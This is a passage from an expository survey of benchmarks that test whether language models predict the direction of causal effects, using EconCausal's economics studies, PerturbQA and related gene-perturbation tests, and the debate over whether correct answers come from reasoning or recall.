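The most serious limit of a separate program is its coverage. STAR works because people chose 19 properties and wrote down how they relate. On more varied text (Section 4), Lian and Forbus's combined system found far fewer quantities than Phi-4 did alone. So a separate program makes most sense when many questions cover one narrow subject, such as the controls of one type of machine, because then it is worth someone's time to write and check the signs.

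These advantages also depend on how good the language model is. In 2023, Curie gained a lot from the program and Davinci gained nothing. Both are far weaker than the models of late 2026. A better model needs less help with reasoning, but it also makes fewer translation errors, so the hybrid improves too.

Beliefs that override the text may be a more lasting problem, because GPT-4o could draw the right diagram and still give the wrong answer. Yamin and colleagues found that on stories told in reverse order, GPT-4o's direct answers often disagreed with its own diagram. A user could ask for both a direct answer and a diagram, and reread the passage whenever they disagree.

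## Can language models predict the direction of effects found in economic studies?

Most of the tests so far gave the model a rule, a passage or a diagram from which the right answer followed. Researchers have also asked models to predict the direction of an effect without giving them a rule. The prompt describes a setting and names two quantities, and the right answer is whatever a published study of that setting reported. The model needs to know the relation between the quantities, in the sense of section 1, and in economics it also needs to know when that relation reverses.

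### One wage increase, two signs

Economists have argued for decades about whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment. In the simplest argument, it does, because a worker who brings in $14 an hour is not worth employing at $15. But the effect can reverse when one employer dominates the local labour market. Suppose the only factory in a town employs ten people at $10 an hour and could attract an eleventh only by paying everyone $11. Each worker brings in $15 an hour. Hiring the eleventh would raise the wage bill from $100 to $121 an hour, which is $21 more for a worker who brings in $15, so the factory doesn't hire. With a minimum wage of $11, the factory has to pay the first ten $11 anyway, so the eleventh adds only $11 to the wage bill and the factory hires.

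In *Minimum Wage Employment Effects and Labor Market Concentration*, Azar, Huet-Vaughn and colleagues (2019) found that minimum-wage increases in a low-wage part of American retail significantly reduced employment in the least concentrated markets, where many employers compete for the same workers. The effect became less negative as concentration rose, and the estimates for the most concentrated markets were positive.

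Studies of a single event can also disagree about the direction of its effect. In April 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while neighbouring Pennsylvania's stayed at $4.25. Card and Krueger (1993), in *Minimum Wages and Employment*, surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in the two states before and after the increase, and found that employment in New Jersey rose by 13% relative to Pennsylvania. Neumark and Wascher (2000), in *The Effect of New Jersey's Minimum Wage Increase on Fast-Food Employment*, used payroll records from 230 restaurants and found that employment fell by 4.6%.

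A similar argument is under way about California, which raised the minimum wage at large fast-food chains to $20 in April 2024. Clemens, Edwards and colleagues (2025), in *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage*, estimate that after two years employment was about 3.5% lower than it would otherwise have been. Dube (2026), in *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage*, ran the analysis in 32 ways and got results ranging from a 0.29% fall in employment to a 0.26% rise for every 1% rise in fast-food wages. So whether a study finds a rise or a fall can depend on the data and the method as well as on the market.

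### Making questions out of published studies

EconCausal, the benchmark from section 1, contains 10,490 pairs of a cause and an effect from 2,595 studies. The figures here come from its 2026 version, whose test questions differ from those of the 2025 original. Lee and colleagues started with working papers that the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, issued between 1991 and 2025. They kept the 5,006 papers that later appeared in five leading economics journals or three leading finance journals. Language models then did most of the work:

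1. GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, reads each paper three times and lists the causes, the effects and the direction of each effect. A pair survives only if it turns up in at least two of the three readings, and the majority decides its sign.
2. A model summarises the setting in at most 100 words, including the period, the place and the people or firms involved. It also marks papers that contain only theory, which drop out.
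3. A model corrects the summary if a particular pair concerns a narrower setting than the paper as a whole.
4. Three other models, from Google, xAI and Alibaba, score each pair on six criteria, such as whether the sign matches the authors' main estimate. This step removed 27.3% of the pairs.

Three economics professors, two of whom helped create the benchmark, then rated 206 pairs from before the last step. They approved 83.5% of all the pairs and 86.6% of those that the models had kept, so the automatic filter improved the quality only a little. They rated the sign as correct or nearly correct in 97.6% of the 206 pairs, so most of the faults lay elsewhere.

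Each pair has one of four labels:

- **+** means that the study reported a statistically significant increase
- **-** means that it reported a statistically significant decrease
- **none** means that it found no statistically significant effect
- **mixed** means that the effect differed between groups or analyses, or that equally central results had opposite signs

Lee and colleagues illustrate the simplest kind of question with a minimum-wage increase from $4.25 to $5.05, the same as New Jersey's. Card and Krueger's paper and Neumark and Wascher's paper both studied the New Jersey increase, and both went from the NBER series to a leading economics journal, so both meet the criteria for inclusion. If the benchmark had one question from each paper, the two summaries would look almost alike, but the right answer would be + for Card and Krueger and - for Neumark and Wascher. The answer key records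 what one study reported, which may differ from the true effect.

### How the models scored

The benchmark has three tasks:

- *Single study* (1,807 questions). The model sees the summary of the setting, the cause and the effect, and chooses a label.
- *Related finding* (415 questions). The prompt also gives the result of another study, which looked at the same or a comparable pair in a different setting. One of the two papers cites the other.
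- *False finding* (1,245 questions). These are the 415 questions again, except that the related study's label is wrong. Each question appears three times, once with each wrong label, and the prompt gives no warning.

Lee and colleagues tested 19 models, 12 from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and seven openly available ones from Meta and Alibaba. The table shows the accuracy of eight of them and the average of all 19:

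| Model | Single study, economics (%) | Single study, finance (%) | Related finding (%) | Related finding, studies disagree (%) | False finding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 83.8 | 83.1 | 90.6 | 80.6 | 87.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (2025) | 83.9 | 82.1 | 86.3 | 62.1 | 73.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 73.4 | 76.2 | 79.3 | 66.1 | 74.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | 74.7 | 75.0 | 80.2 | 61.3 | 79.0 |
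| GPT-5.2 (2025) | 72.9 | 73.4 | 76.9 | 47.6 | 66.4 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 66.2 | 65.8 | 64.6 | 33.9 | 40.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 71.5 | 69.0 | 79.5 | 39.5 | 70.8 |
| Qwen3 8B (2025) | 71.9 | 66.7 | 72.0 | 13.7 | 28.9 |
| Average of 19 models | 68.96 | 67.48 | 74.75 | 44.27 | 58.66 |

The best models reached about 84% accuracy on single studies, well above the roughly 57% that always answering + would probably get on the economics questions.

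The models averaged 74.75% when given a related finding. The two studies have the same label in 291 of the 415 questions, so a program that copied the related finding's label would score 70.12%, only 4.63 points less. Five of the 19 models scored below that. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better, answering correctly about 95% of the time when the labels matched and 80.6% of the time when they differed.

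### Why a related finding can hurt

To find out what the related finding contributed, Lee and colleagues asked the same 415 questions without it, and again with an unrelated finding in its place. These are the averages over the 19 models:

| The prompt also contains | Studies agree, 291 questions (%) | Studies disagree, 124 questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| no other finding | 83.32 | 55.81 |
| an unrelated finding | 79.42 | 51.83 |
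| the related finding | 87.74 | 44.27 |

An unrelated finding lowered scores by about four points in both columns, so extra text slightly distracts the models. The related finding raised scores in one column and lowered them in the other. When the studies disagreed, the models gave the other study's label 44.06% of the time, almost exactly as often as the right one. Without seeing that study, they would have given its label about 28% of the time.

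Some of this is unavoidable. Anyone who uses evidence will do better when it points the right way, as it did here 70% of the time, and worse when it doesn't. The questions on which the studies disagree are also harder to begin with, as the first row shows. Only 50 of the 124 are reversals between + and -, and the rest involve "none" or "mixed". So the fall to 44.27% doesn't by itself show bad reasoning.

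The stronger evidence is that the related finding didn't help overall. In a typical model it corrected about 13 answers among the 291 questions and spoiled about 14 among the 124, so average accuracy went from 75.10% to 74.75%. A model that could identify which findings carry over to a new setting would have gained more than it lost. For the minimum wage, it would have to take into account that one study concerns a city with hundreds of restaurants and the other a town with a single large employer, and why that difference can change the effect.

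The length of the summaries isn't the main problem, though they may leave out the detail that matters. Tripling the limit to 300 words raised average accuracy by only 0.66 points. Most of the models' score came from knowing what usually happens, rather than from the setting. On the 273 different cause-and-effect pairs in the 415 questions, they averaged 67.96% with no description of the setting and 73.61% with one.

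The false findings strongly influenced the models' answers, which changed between versions of a question in 48.82% of cases even though the three versions differ only in the false label. In one example, a study had found that government spending raises a country's output, but the prompt reported that it lowers output. GPT-5.2 still correctly chose + for the new setting. However, it attributed the false minus sign to the monetary policy in the earlier study, giving a plausible explanation for an effect the study had not found.

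More reasoning didn't reliably improve accuracy. On samples of 100 questions, GPT-5 did better with low reasoning effort than with minimal effort. Beyond that, extra reasoning in GPT-5 and Claude Haiku lowered accuracy on false findings by an average of 9.7 points, and the models agreed with the false label correspondingly more often.

### What "none" leaves out

The models were much better at some labels than others. The figures below are averages over all 19 models:

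| Task | + (%) | - (%) | None (%) | Mixed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single study, economics | 80.26 | 66.18 | 18.09 | 13.68 |
| Single study, finance | 80.63 | 64.53 | 10.02 | 24.85 |
| Related finding | 83.49 | 72.57 | 24.36 | 49.12 |
| False finding | 65.93 | 52.79 | 24.19 | 53.22 |
| Average of the four rows | 77.58 | 64.02 | 19.16 | 35.22 |

If about 57% of the economics answers are +, the scores in the first row imply that about a third are - and about a tenth are "none" or "mixed". A model that never answered "none" or "mixed" would then lose only about ten points.

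The label "none" is also partly unpredictable, because it depends on the size of the study as well as on the effect. Suppose a training course raises earnings by 2% wherever it runs. A large study with a margin of error of one point gets a range of 1% to 3%, which excludes zero, so its label is +. A small study with a margin of three points gets a range of -1% to 5%, which includes zero, so its label is "none". To predict the labels, a model would need to know how precise each study was, and a 100-word summary may not include that information.

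So "none" differs from the sign 0 in section 1, which means that changing the cause has no effect. A very precise study that finds almost no effect supports a 0, while a small and noisy one supports hardly any conclusion, but EconCausal labels both "none". When a model answers + and the benchmark's label is "none", the model may be right about the actual effect but wrong about the study's result. This can't explain all the errors, since some of the "none" studies must have been precise, but the benchmark doesn't separate the two cases.

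The label "mixed" has a similar problem. It covers both a policy that helps women and hurts men and one that works for a year and then backfires. The label also depends on whether the authors chose to emphasise the difference or report one overall effect.

GPT-4o usually gave an answer even when it lacked the information to do so. Lee and colleagues removed the setting from the single-study questions and added the option "unknown", which GPT-4o chose for only 6.8% of the economics questions and 9.4% of the finance questions.

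### Has the model read the study?

All the papers behind the main questions are public, and many are famous, so a model may remember a result instead of predicting it. Lee and colleagues took 68 single-study questions, each from a different paper, and asked the models to identify the paper from the setting, the cause and the effect. A model had to give the title, at least one author and the journal. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 77.9% of the papers, Gemini 3 Flash 58.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 47.1%. These three also had the highest scores on the single-study economics questions. Claude Opus 4.6 identified 26.5% and GPT-5.2 7.4%.

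Within each model, accuracy was not clearly related to whether the model identified the paper. This is weak evidence against memorization, because Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 53 of the 68 papers, leaving only 15 for comparison. A model can also reproduce a finding from its training data without being able to identify the source.

A second check used 101 new questions with related findings, all about papers that NBER issued after August 2025. Average accuracy fell only from 74.75% to 72.17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 90.60% to 82.18% and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell by 21 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 rose by five. The new questions may be easier or harder than the old ones, so this test can't determine how much recall contributes to accuracy.

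*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) has a cleaner design. Vivalt gave language models the detailed plans that economists often register before running an experiment. The models had no web access, and she compared their forecasts with results that came out after each model's training data ended. She dropped any paper with earlier public traces of its findings, such as a seminar abstract.

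The models forecast the size of each effect in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the outcome normally varies from person to person. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the newest model in the test, forecast 862 effects from 21 papers, and half of its forecasts were within 0.053 of the reported result. Guessing the average effect from the other papers gave a typical error of 0.082. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did almost as well as GPT-6 Astra by mean squared error. Recall therefore doesn't fully explain good predictions in economics.

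Vivalt doesn't report how often the models got the direction right. Relatively few of the reported effects were harmful, so a forecaster who always expected a small benefit would get most directions right. The studies with detailed plans may also be the easiest to forecast.

Two other studies support the same conclusion. *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4, a 2023 model, to simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects were too large, but they correlated strongly with the real ones, even for studies that weren't public at the model's cutoff. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments, with lower accuracy on topics such as ethnicity and social norms. Those experiments came from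 well-known papers, so recall could account for more of that score.

### The comparison with economists

The three professors who had checked the benchmark also answered ten questions from each task, more than eight months later:

| Task | Economists (%) | Average of 12 commercial models, same questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single study, economics | 35.6 | 55.8 |
| Single study, finance | 70.0 | 91.7 |
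| Related finding | 70.0 | 68.9 |
| Related finding, studies disagree | 47.2 | 36.3 |
| False finding | 23.3 | 50.3 |

This comparison is rough because each task has only 30 human answers, and half of them concern the same five questions. One more correct answer raises a score by at least three points, so the economists' 11-point lead when the studies disagree could be luck. Many questions also fell outside their specialities, and an economist who works on labour markets may know little about corporate bonds. False findings seem to mislead people too, since the economists got only seven of the 30 answers on that task right. A fair test of human expertise would need many more economists, answering questions in their own fields.

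### Which way do the errors lean?

People with different political views expect different answers to some economic questions. Those who favour government intervention tend to expect that a higher minimum wage won't reduce employment, while those who favour free markets tend to expect that it will. In April 2026, part of the EconCausal team published *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models lean towards one side.

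Four language models looked at each of the 10,490 pairs, without the result, and stated what each of the two views would expect. The views differed in 1,056 cases. In 878 of these, the published result matched one of the views, with 507 on the intervention side and 371 on the market side. Two economics professors reviewed 126 of the classifications and accepted 93.6% and 98.4% of them. The researchers then asked 20 models for the sign, using the prompt from the single-study task:

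| Models | Result fits the intervention view (%) | Result fits the market view (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 commercial models | 72.5 | 64.1 | +8.5 |
| 7 open models | 66.1 | 51.9 | +14.2 |

The gap was positive for 17 of the 20 models. The exceptions were Gemini 3 Flash (-0.4), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (-0.9) and Claude Opus 4.6 (-3.3). Healthcare had the largest gap, at about 20 points, while trade had a gap of one point. Matching the two groups of questions by subject and difficulty reduced the average gap from 10.5 points to 9.5, and it stayed positive when the prompt was reworded.

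These gaps overstate the bias, though, because 57.7% of the published results favour the intervention side. A program that picked the intervention answer at random 57.7% of the time would match that share, but it would still be right on 57.7% of the first group and 42.3% of the second, a gap of 15.4 points.

The direction of the errors is a better measure. The imaginary program would make about 214 errors in each direction, so the difference would be zero. Lee and colleagues calculated this difference as a share of all errors and got +2.3% for the commercial models and +7.3% for the open ones. Among predictions that matched one of the two views, 59.5% were on the intervention side, less than two points above the share in the published results. On average, then, the models lean slightly towards intervention.

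Individual models lean much further. The difference was +16.9% for Qwen3 8B and +14.5% for Grok 3 mini, a 2025 model from xAI, while Claude Opus 4.6 leaned towards the market view at -10.2%. Training may be part of the reason. Qwen3 8B's accuracy gap was 9.9 points before it was trained to follow instructions and 20.3 points afterwards. More recent models tended to have smaller or slightly negative gaps.

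The published results are also an imperfect standard for judging bias. Economists choose which policies to study and journals choose which findings to print, so the 57.7% may not match the true share of effects. A model that matched the literature perfectly would also reproduce any slant in it.

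## Can language models predict which way gene activity will change?

In economics, two careful studies of the same policy can disagree about whether it raises or lowers an outcome. Biologists can test a gene's effects more directly by switching it off in living cells and measuring how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. These experiments have produced a large collection of results showing whether switching off one gene raises or lowers the activity of another, which researchers now use to test language models.

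### Switching off one gene

A cell uses a gene by copying it into RNA, usually as the first step in making a protein, so the amount of RNA shows how active the gene is. In a Perturb-seq experiment, biologists use a tool called CRISPR interference to greatly reduce the copying of one gene. They then count the RNA from the other genes in each cell and compare the counts with those in untreated cells to see whether each gene's activity rose, fell or stayed about the same.

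Silencing a gene is an intervention, so a common cause, such as the size of the fire in section 1, can't explain the result. Newsham, Kovačević and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Inference of Causal Structures in Biology*, therefore use these experiments as an answer key. If silencing gene A significantly changes gene C, they draw an arrow from A to C. The arrow stands for the total effect, which may pass through other genes. Because silencing reduces A, the arrow is negative if C goes up and positive if C goes down.

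Humans have about 20,000 genes, which makes about 400 million ordered pairs of genes for each type of cell. Testing them all would be too expensive, so a program that could predict the results would help biologists decide which genes to silence next.

Wu, Littman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualizing Biological Perturbation Experiments Through Language*, turned existing experiments into a set of questions called PerturbQA. It has two main kinds:

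- *Detection*: does silencing gene A change the activity of gene C?
- *Direction*: given that C changes, does it go up or down?

There are 84,550 direction questions, about eight times the number of cause-and-effect pairs in EconCausal. They cover four cell lines, which are populations of cells that laboratories keep growing indefinitely. K562 and Jurkat come from leukaemias, HepG2 from a liver cancer and RPE1 from the retina. A quarter of the silenced genes in each line are reserved for testing, so a model never trains on the results of silencing those genes in that line.

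### Following a chain through a cell

A model could in principle predict whether a gene's activity will rise or fall by following a chain of known effects. For example, the protein MDM2 blocks p53, a protein that stops damaged cells from dividing. p53 does this partly by activating the gene CDKN1A. If biologists silence MDM2, p53 rises, and so does CDKN1A. Multiplying the signs of the links gives the same answer. MDM2's effect on p53 is negative and p53's effect on CDKN1A is positive, so MDM2's overall effect on CDKN1A is negative, and silencing MDM2 raises CDKN1A.

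In a longer chain, RPL11 inhibits MDM2, MDM2 inhibits p53, and p53 activates CDKN1A. The signs -, - and + multiply to +, so silencing RPL11 should lower CDKN1A. But the text a model reads may not include these signs. *S1Pert* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses RPL11 and CDKN1A to illustrate the gene descriptions that its prediction system reads. In its description, RPL11 "regulates MDM2-p53 signaling", which doesn't reveal whether more RPL11 means more p53 or less.

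Even with every sign known, a cell can defeat the prediction in several ways:

- *Parallel routes.* RPL11 is also a part of the ribosome, the machinery that makes proteins. Silencing it therefore disturbs the cell by a second route, and the signs don't determine which route has the larger effect.
- *Compensation.* p53 also activates MDM2, which blocks p53. When something else raises p53, this loop pulls it back down, and the change in CDKN1A may be too small to detect.
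- *Differences between cells.* K562 cells have no working p53, so silencing MDM2 can't raise CDKN1A through p53 there, although it can in RPE1 cells.

Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring Dense Response Contrasts to Distinguish Unseen Perturbations*, tested how well multiplying signs predicts the direction of change in real data. They combined four databases of signed links between genes and looked for paths of up to three links from the silenced gene to the measured one, ending in a link that regulates gene activity. They found such paths for about 16% of the 16,208 direction questions in the test set, but for two-thirds of those, different paths gave opposite signs. By taking a majority vote among the paths, they could answer about 10% of all the questions, with a balanced accuracy of 53.7%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of rises and the share of falls predicted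 correctly, so guessing scores 50%.) When they accepted an answer only if all paths agreed, they could answer 4% of the questions, with a balanced accuracy of 48.9%.

The method of section 2 hardly works here. Its arithmetic is still valid, but the databases leave out most of the links and don't record how strong the links are or in which cells they operate.

### How SUMMER uses past experiments

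Wu and colleagues calculated each method's AUROC separately for every measured gene, then averaged the results. For a gene such as CDKN1A, each experiment in which it went up is paired with each experiment in which it went down. The AUROC is the share of pairs in which the method gives the higher score to the experiment where the gene went up, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect method gives 1. A method based only on how often CDKN1A goes up gives every experiment the same score, so its AUROC is also 0.5.

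The competitors include two graph networks, GAT and GEARS, which are neural networks that pass information along the links between genes. Another is scGPT, which learned from measurements of many individual cells much as a language model learns from text. GenePT uses an OpenAI model to turn a written description of each gene or its protein into a list of numbers, and a simple classifier learns from the lists. These are the direction scores:

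| Method | Jurkat | HepG2 | RPE1 | K562 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, direct answer | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B, reasoning from gene summaries | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| scGPT | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| GenePT, protein descriptions | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| GEARS | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| GAT | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| SUMMER | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

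SUMMER, Wu and colleagues' own method, also uses Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model from 2024. First, a larger Llama model summarises what the databases contain about each gene. SUMMER then retrieves up to 15 results from past experiments on related genes. The small model works through a series of guiding questions about the summaries and results before giving its answer.

The language model did no better than guessing until it received the past results. Zheng and colleagues confirmed that these results matter most by deleting parts of SUMMER's prompt. Removing the gene descriptions lowered its balanced accuracy on direction within each gene only from 70.2% to 68.9%, while removing the results lowered it to 50.8%. When they swapped results between the retrieved genes in about a third of the Jurkat questions, the score for all the Jurkat questions fell from 67.0% to 62.2%. SUMMER was therefore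 copying directions from similar experiments, with some skill in choosing which ones, rather than deriving them from the biology in its prompt.

Wu and colleagues also read 300 of SUMMER's answers to detection questions and found that it often confused the direction of causation. Suppose gene C controls both A and B. Silencing B has no effect on A, but SUMMER could predict a change because the two are connected.

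### Training on explanations

Phillips, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Biological Reasoning in LLMs via Synthetic Reasoning Traces*, tried to teach a model the biology instead. They gave o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, experimental results and had it explain each one. Another model graded the explanations, and the researchers kept only those rated "excellent", about 2% of what the full training data could have supplied. They then fine-tuned a Llama-based model with 8 billion parameters on these explanations to make SynthPert.

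They also combined the two PerturbQA questions into one with three possible answers, since a biologist doesn't know in advance which genes will change. The table gives accuracy and the F1 score for each answer:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | F1, unchanged | F1, up | F1, down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 8B model | 15 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Trained on results without explanations | 52 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
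| o4-mini | 52 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| SynthPert | 89 | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

SynthPert scored 37 points higher than o4-mini, the model that wrote its training material. About 85% of the genes were unchanged, so a program that always answered "unchanged" would score 85%. SynthPert recognised 97% of the unchanged genes and o4-mini only 54%, and that difference accounts for the entire gain (0.43 × 85 ≈ 37 points).

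SynthPert found 53% of the genes that went down, and about half of its "down" answers were right, a clear improvement. It found only 14% of the genes that went up. o4-mini found 62% of those, but it answered "up" so often that only 12% of its "up" answers were right.

Phillips and colleagues checked whether SynthPert had merely learned that "unchanged" is the most common answer. They retrained it on equal numbers of the three answers, and it did about as well, which rules out that shortcut. SynthPert may have learned another shortcut from its training explanations, which o4-mini wrote. o4-mini tended to treat a lack of literature connecting a little-studied gene to a pathway as evidence that no connection exists, an assumption that is usually right in these data.

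### Drugs instead of silenced genes

Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Multi-Agent Reasoning for Biological Perturbation Prediction*, built a similar test for drugs, LINCSQA, which asks only for the direction of change. It covers 193 combinations of a drug and a cell line, each with up to ten genes whose activity rose and ten whose activity fell. They kept only genes that moved the same way in at least 70% of the experiments with that drug and whose response was plausible given how the drug works, so the test leaves out the more surprising results.

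Even so, most language models did little better than guessing. Eight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters had AUROCs between 0.41 and 0.66 across the eight tissue types. The best of them, Qwen3 30B, averaged 0.55.

In one of the paper's examples, the protein ERK activates the gene DUSP6 in melanoma cells, and the DUSP6 protein then switches ERK off. A drug that blocks MEK, the protein that activates ERK, leaves less active ERK, so DUSP6 goes down. Language models often wrongly answer "up" because they use DUSP6's effect on ERK, but the question depends on ERK's effect on DUSP6.

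Kim and colleagues' own system, PBio-Agent, starts with the genes that are easiest to predict and uses its reasoning about them to predict the harder ones. For the MEK drug, it would first predict that well-known ERK targets go down, then use this to predict DUSP6. It averaged 0.63 on LINCSQA with an 8-billion-parameter model. That score may be partly due to a trained graph network whose predictions the system could consult during the test. On PerturbQA's direction questions, PBio-Agent averaged 0.65, against 0.64 for SUMMER.

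The paper also tests whether PBio-Agent accounts for cell type. Two of the drugs attack a mutant protein that only one of six cell lines has, and PBio-Agent's predictions matched the measurements best in that line. In another test, its predictions matched better in lung cancer cells that respond to a drug than in cells with a mutation that lets signals bypass the blocked protein. Kim and colleagues count this as understanding of context, but a model that always predicted the textbook response, whatever the cell line, would show the same pattern, because that response occurs only where the drug works. Predicting what happens in the resistant cells would be a stricter test.

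### Do language models beat simple rules?

The simplest rule for detection is to give each gene its most common answer from past experiments. If CDKN1A usually changed, the rule predicts that it will change again, whichever gene is silenced. On PerturbQA's detection questions, this rule got a macro-F1 of 0.881, higher than every language model and biological prediction model that Zheng and colleagues tested except their own new method. SUMMER scored 12.5 points lower. AROMA, a language model trained to reason about biological mechanisms, gave the same answer as the rule 96.8% of the time, and when its answer differed, it was wrong more often than right.

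AROMA's explanations make it look as if it does more than this. For the silencing of the gene ACSS2, it correctly predicted that the cell's energy production would suffer, then predicted that the gene MT-ND3 "may increase to compensate". It cited studies for the earlier steps but not for that one, and MT-ND3 usually goes up anyway. Compensation is real, but it can also be used to justify whatever answer a gene's history suggests.

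Other language models predict change too often. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Plausibility Is Not Prediction*, found that with one standard prompt a model answered "yes" to 92.1% of detection questions about drugs, when "yes" was correct for 29.0%. A model can find a plausible connection between almost any drug and gene.

The rule based on a gene's history can't help a biologist choose which gene to silence, because it gives the same answer whichever gene is silenced. Other simple methods can help with that choice. Fawkes, Hodgson and Hartford (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs and Reasoning LLMs*, predict the effect of silencing a gene by averaging the measured effects of silencing its neighbours in databases of related genes. They compare this to breaking parts of a car, where damaging two parts of the suspension has more similar effects than damaging the suspension and the engine.

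This average beat every model in their comparison except TxPert, a more elaborate graph network. They then trained Qwen3 4B, a small language model, to add and remove neighbours, with a reward for better predictions. These are the correlations between predicted and measured changes on HepG2, which reflect both the size and the direction of the changes:

| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| average of the neighbours | 0.478 |
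| neighbours edited by Gemini 2.5 Pro, without special training | 0.473 |
| neighbours edited by the trained Qwen3 4B | 0.486 |
| TxPert | 0.485 |
| repeat of the same experiment (estimate) | 0.632 |

The language model helped, but much less than the database did. Fawkes and colleagues call their method a proof of concept because its training takes far more compute than most alternatives.

In the PerturbQA table, language models predict direction better than several biological models. Models trained only on cell measurements can be very weak at it. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the signs inside such models matched silencing experiments in K562 cells 56.4% of the time. But the best direction scores come from Zheng and colleagues' RELAY, which doesn't use a language model. RELAY starts from each gene's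 average response and adjusts it using the full measurements from similar silenced genes, while SUMMER uses only a few up-or-down labels. RELAY's AUROC for direction averaged 0.86 over the four cell lines. In the same paper, SUMMER scored 0.70 to 0.76 on K562, depending on how many answers were averaged.

Nearly all the language models in these direction tests are small, and the leading models of late 2026 may do better. In *AssayBench* (2026), a related test, models predict which genes matter in an experiment but not the direction of their effect. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 outperformed smaller models, but ranking genes by how often they had mattered in earlier experiments was still competitive.

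### Direction and detection are different skills

PerturbQA makes it possible to compare the two skills on the same cell lines. These are average AUROCs over the four lines:

| Method | Detection | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, direct answer | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| GEARS | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| 8B model trained on results without explanations | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| SUMMER | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| SynthPert | 0.75 | 0.69 |

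Training on results alone taught the 8B model something about which genes change but almost nothing about the direction of change. GEARS shows the opposite pattern, doing better on direction than on detecting which genes change. SynthPert improved on SUMMER by 0.16 on detection but by less than 0.05 on direction, so the explanations mostly helped it recognize when a gene's activity doesn't change, and "no change" was the answer language models handled worst in economics.

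As with the label "none" in economics, the answer to a detection question depends on the experiment as well as the biology. Sheng and colleagues point out that many datasets label a gene "unchanged" whenever the measured change isn't statistically significant. They instead use that label only when the data show the gene's activity stayed within a factor of 1.2 of its level in untreated cells, and they leave unclear cases out of training.

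Direction questions avoid this problem because they include only genes that clearly changed. But they also give the model information a biologist wouldn't have. SynthPert's direction score of 0.69 is for genes already known to change. When it also had to predict whether a gene changed, it missed 86% of the genes that went up.

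## Do correct answers come from reasoning or from recall?

A language model that correctly answers that less rain leaves the land drier may have worked this out from the relation between rain and dampness, or it may be repeating something from its training text. The answer looks the same either way, and researchers disagree about how much of the models' success is repetition.

### Causal parrots

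Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, argue that language models recite causal knowledge without understanding it. Their example is that temperature falls with altitude. A scientist can discover this by measuring both quantities in many cities and mountain ranges, while a language model can learn it from a Wikipedia article. Zečević and colleagues count only learning from measurements as understanding.

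Zečević and colleagues start from a theorem in causal inference that records of what varies together can't establish what causes what without added causal assumptions. (The fire records in section 1 are an example.) A program that learns only from such records therefore shouldn't be able to answer causal questions. But text also contains statements about causes, and a model can learn which statement usually follows which question. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that this explains every correct causal answer a language model gives.

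"Causal Parrots" suggests that language models answer causal questions correctly by repeating causal facts from their training text. The paper doesn't prove this, and it describes tracing answers back to that text as barely feasible. It instead tests how well models answer. On 20 questions such as "If A causes B and B causes C does A cause C?", GPT-3 got 45% right and GPT-4 got 100%. GPT-4 may have trained on these questions, since an earlier version of the paper was online. But it also correctly answered all six questions about chains of invented things such as "Quab" and "Blaong", while GPT-3 got none right.

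Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* that models continue text in likely ways and don't check the result against the world, so a model trained only on astrology would give astrologically plausible answers.

The opposing view is that applying a relation to an unseen case is reasoning, however the relation was learned. Most people also learn from books that air gets colder with altitude, and a hiker who uses that fact to decide to pack a sweater for the summit has surely reasoned. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) proposes a similar standard, under which a model has absorbed the causal structure, at least in its behaviour, if it recognises that a question has changed a premise and reasons correctly under the new one.

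Taken literally, the parrot conjecture doesn't easily explain answers about Quab and Blaong, because training text is unlikely to contain facts about them. A defender could reply that GPT-4 had learned the pattern "X causes Y, Y causes Z, so X causes Z", but a pattern that works whatever words fill the slots is hard to distinguish from a rule of inference. Experiments can still test how far a model's patterns carry over to new cases. That question matters mostly for *applying* relations, since recalling a true fact is a good way of *knowing* one, in the sense of section 1.

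### When the test questions are in the training data

Recall is a bigger problem when a model has already been trained on the question set used to test it. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) introduced T0, a family of models trained on many existing question sets. Every version of T0 was trained on QuaRel, QuaRTz and WIQA.

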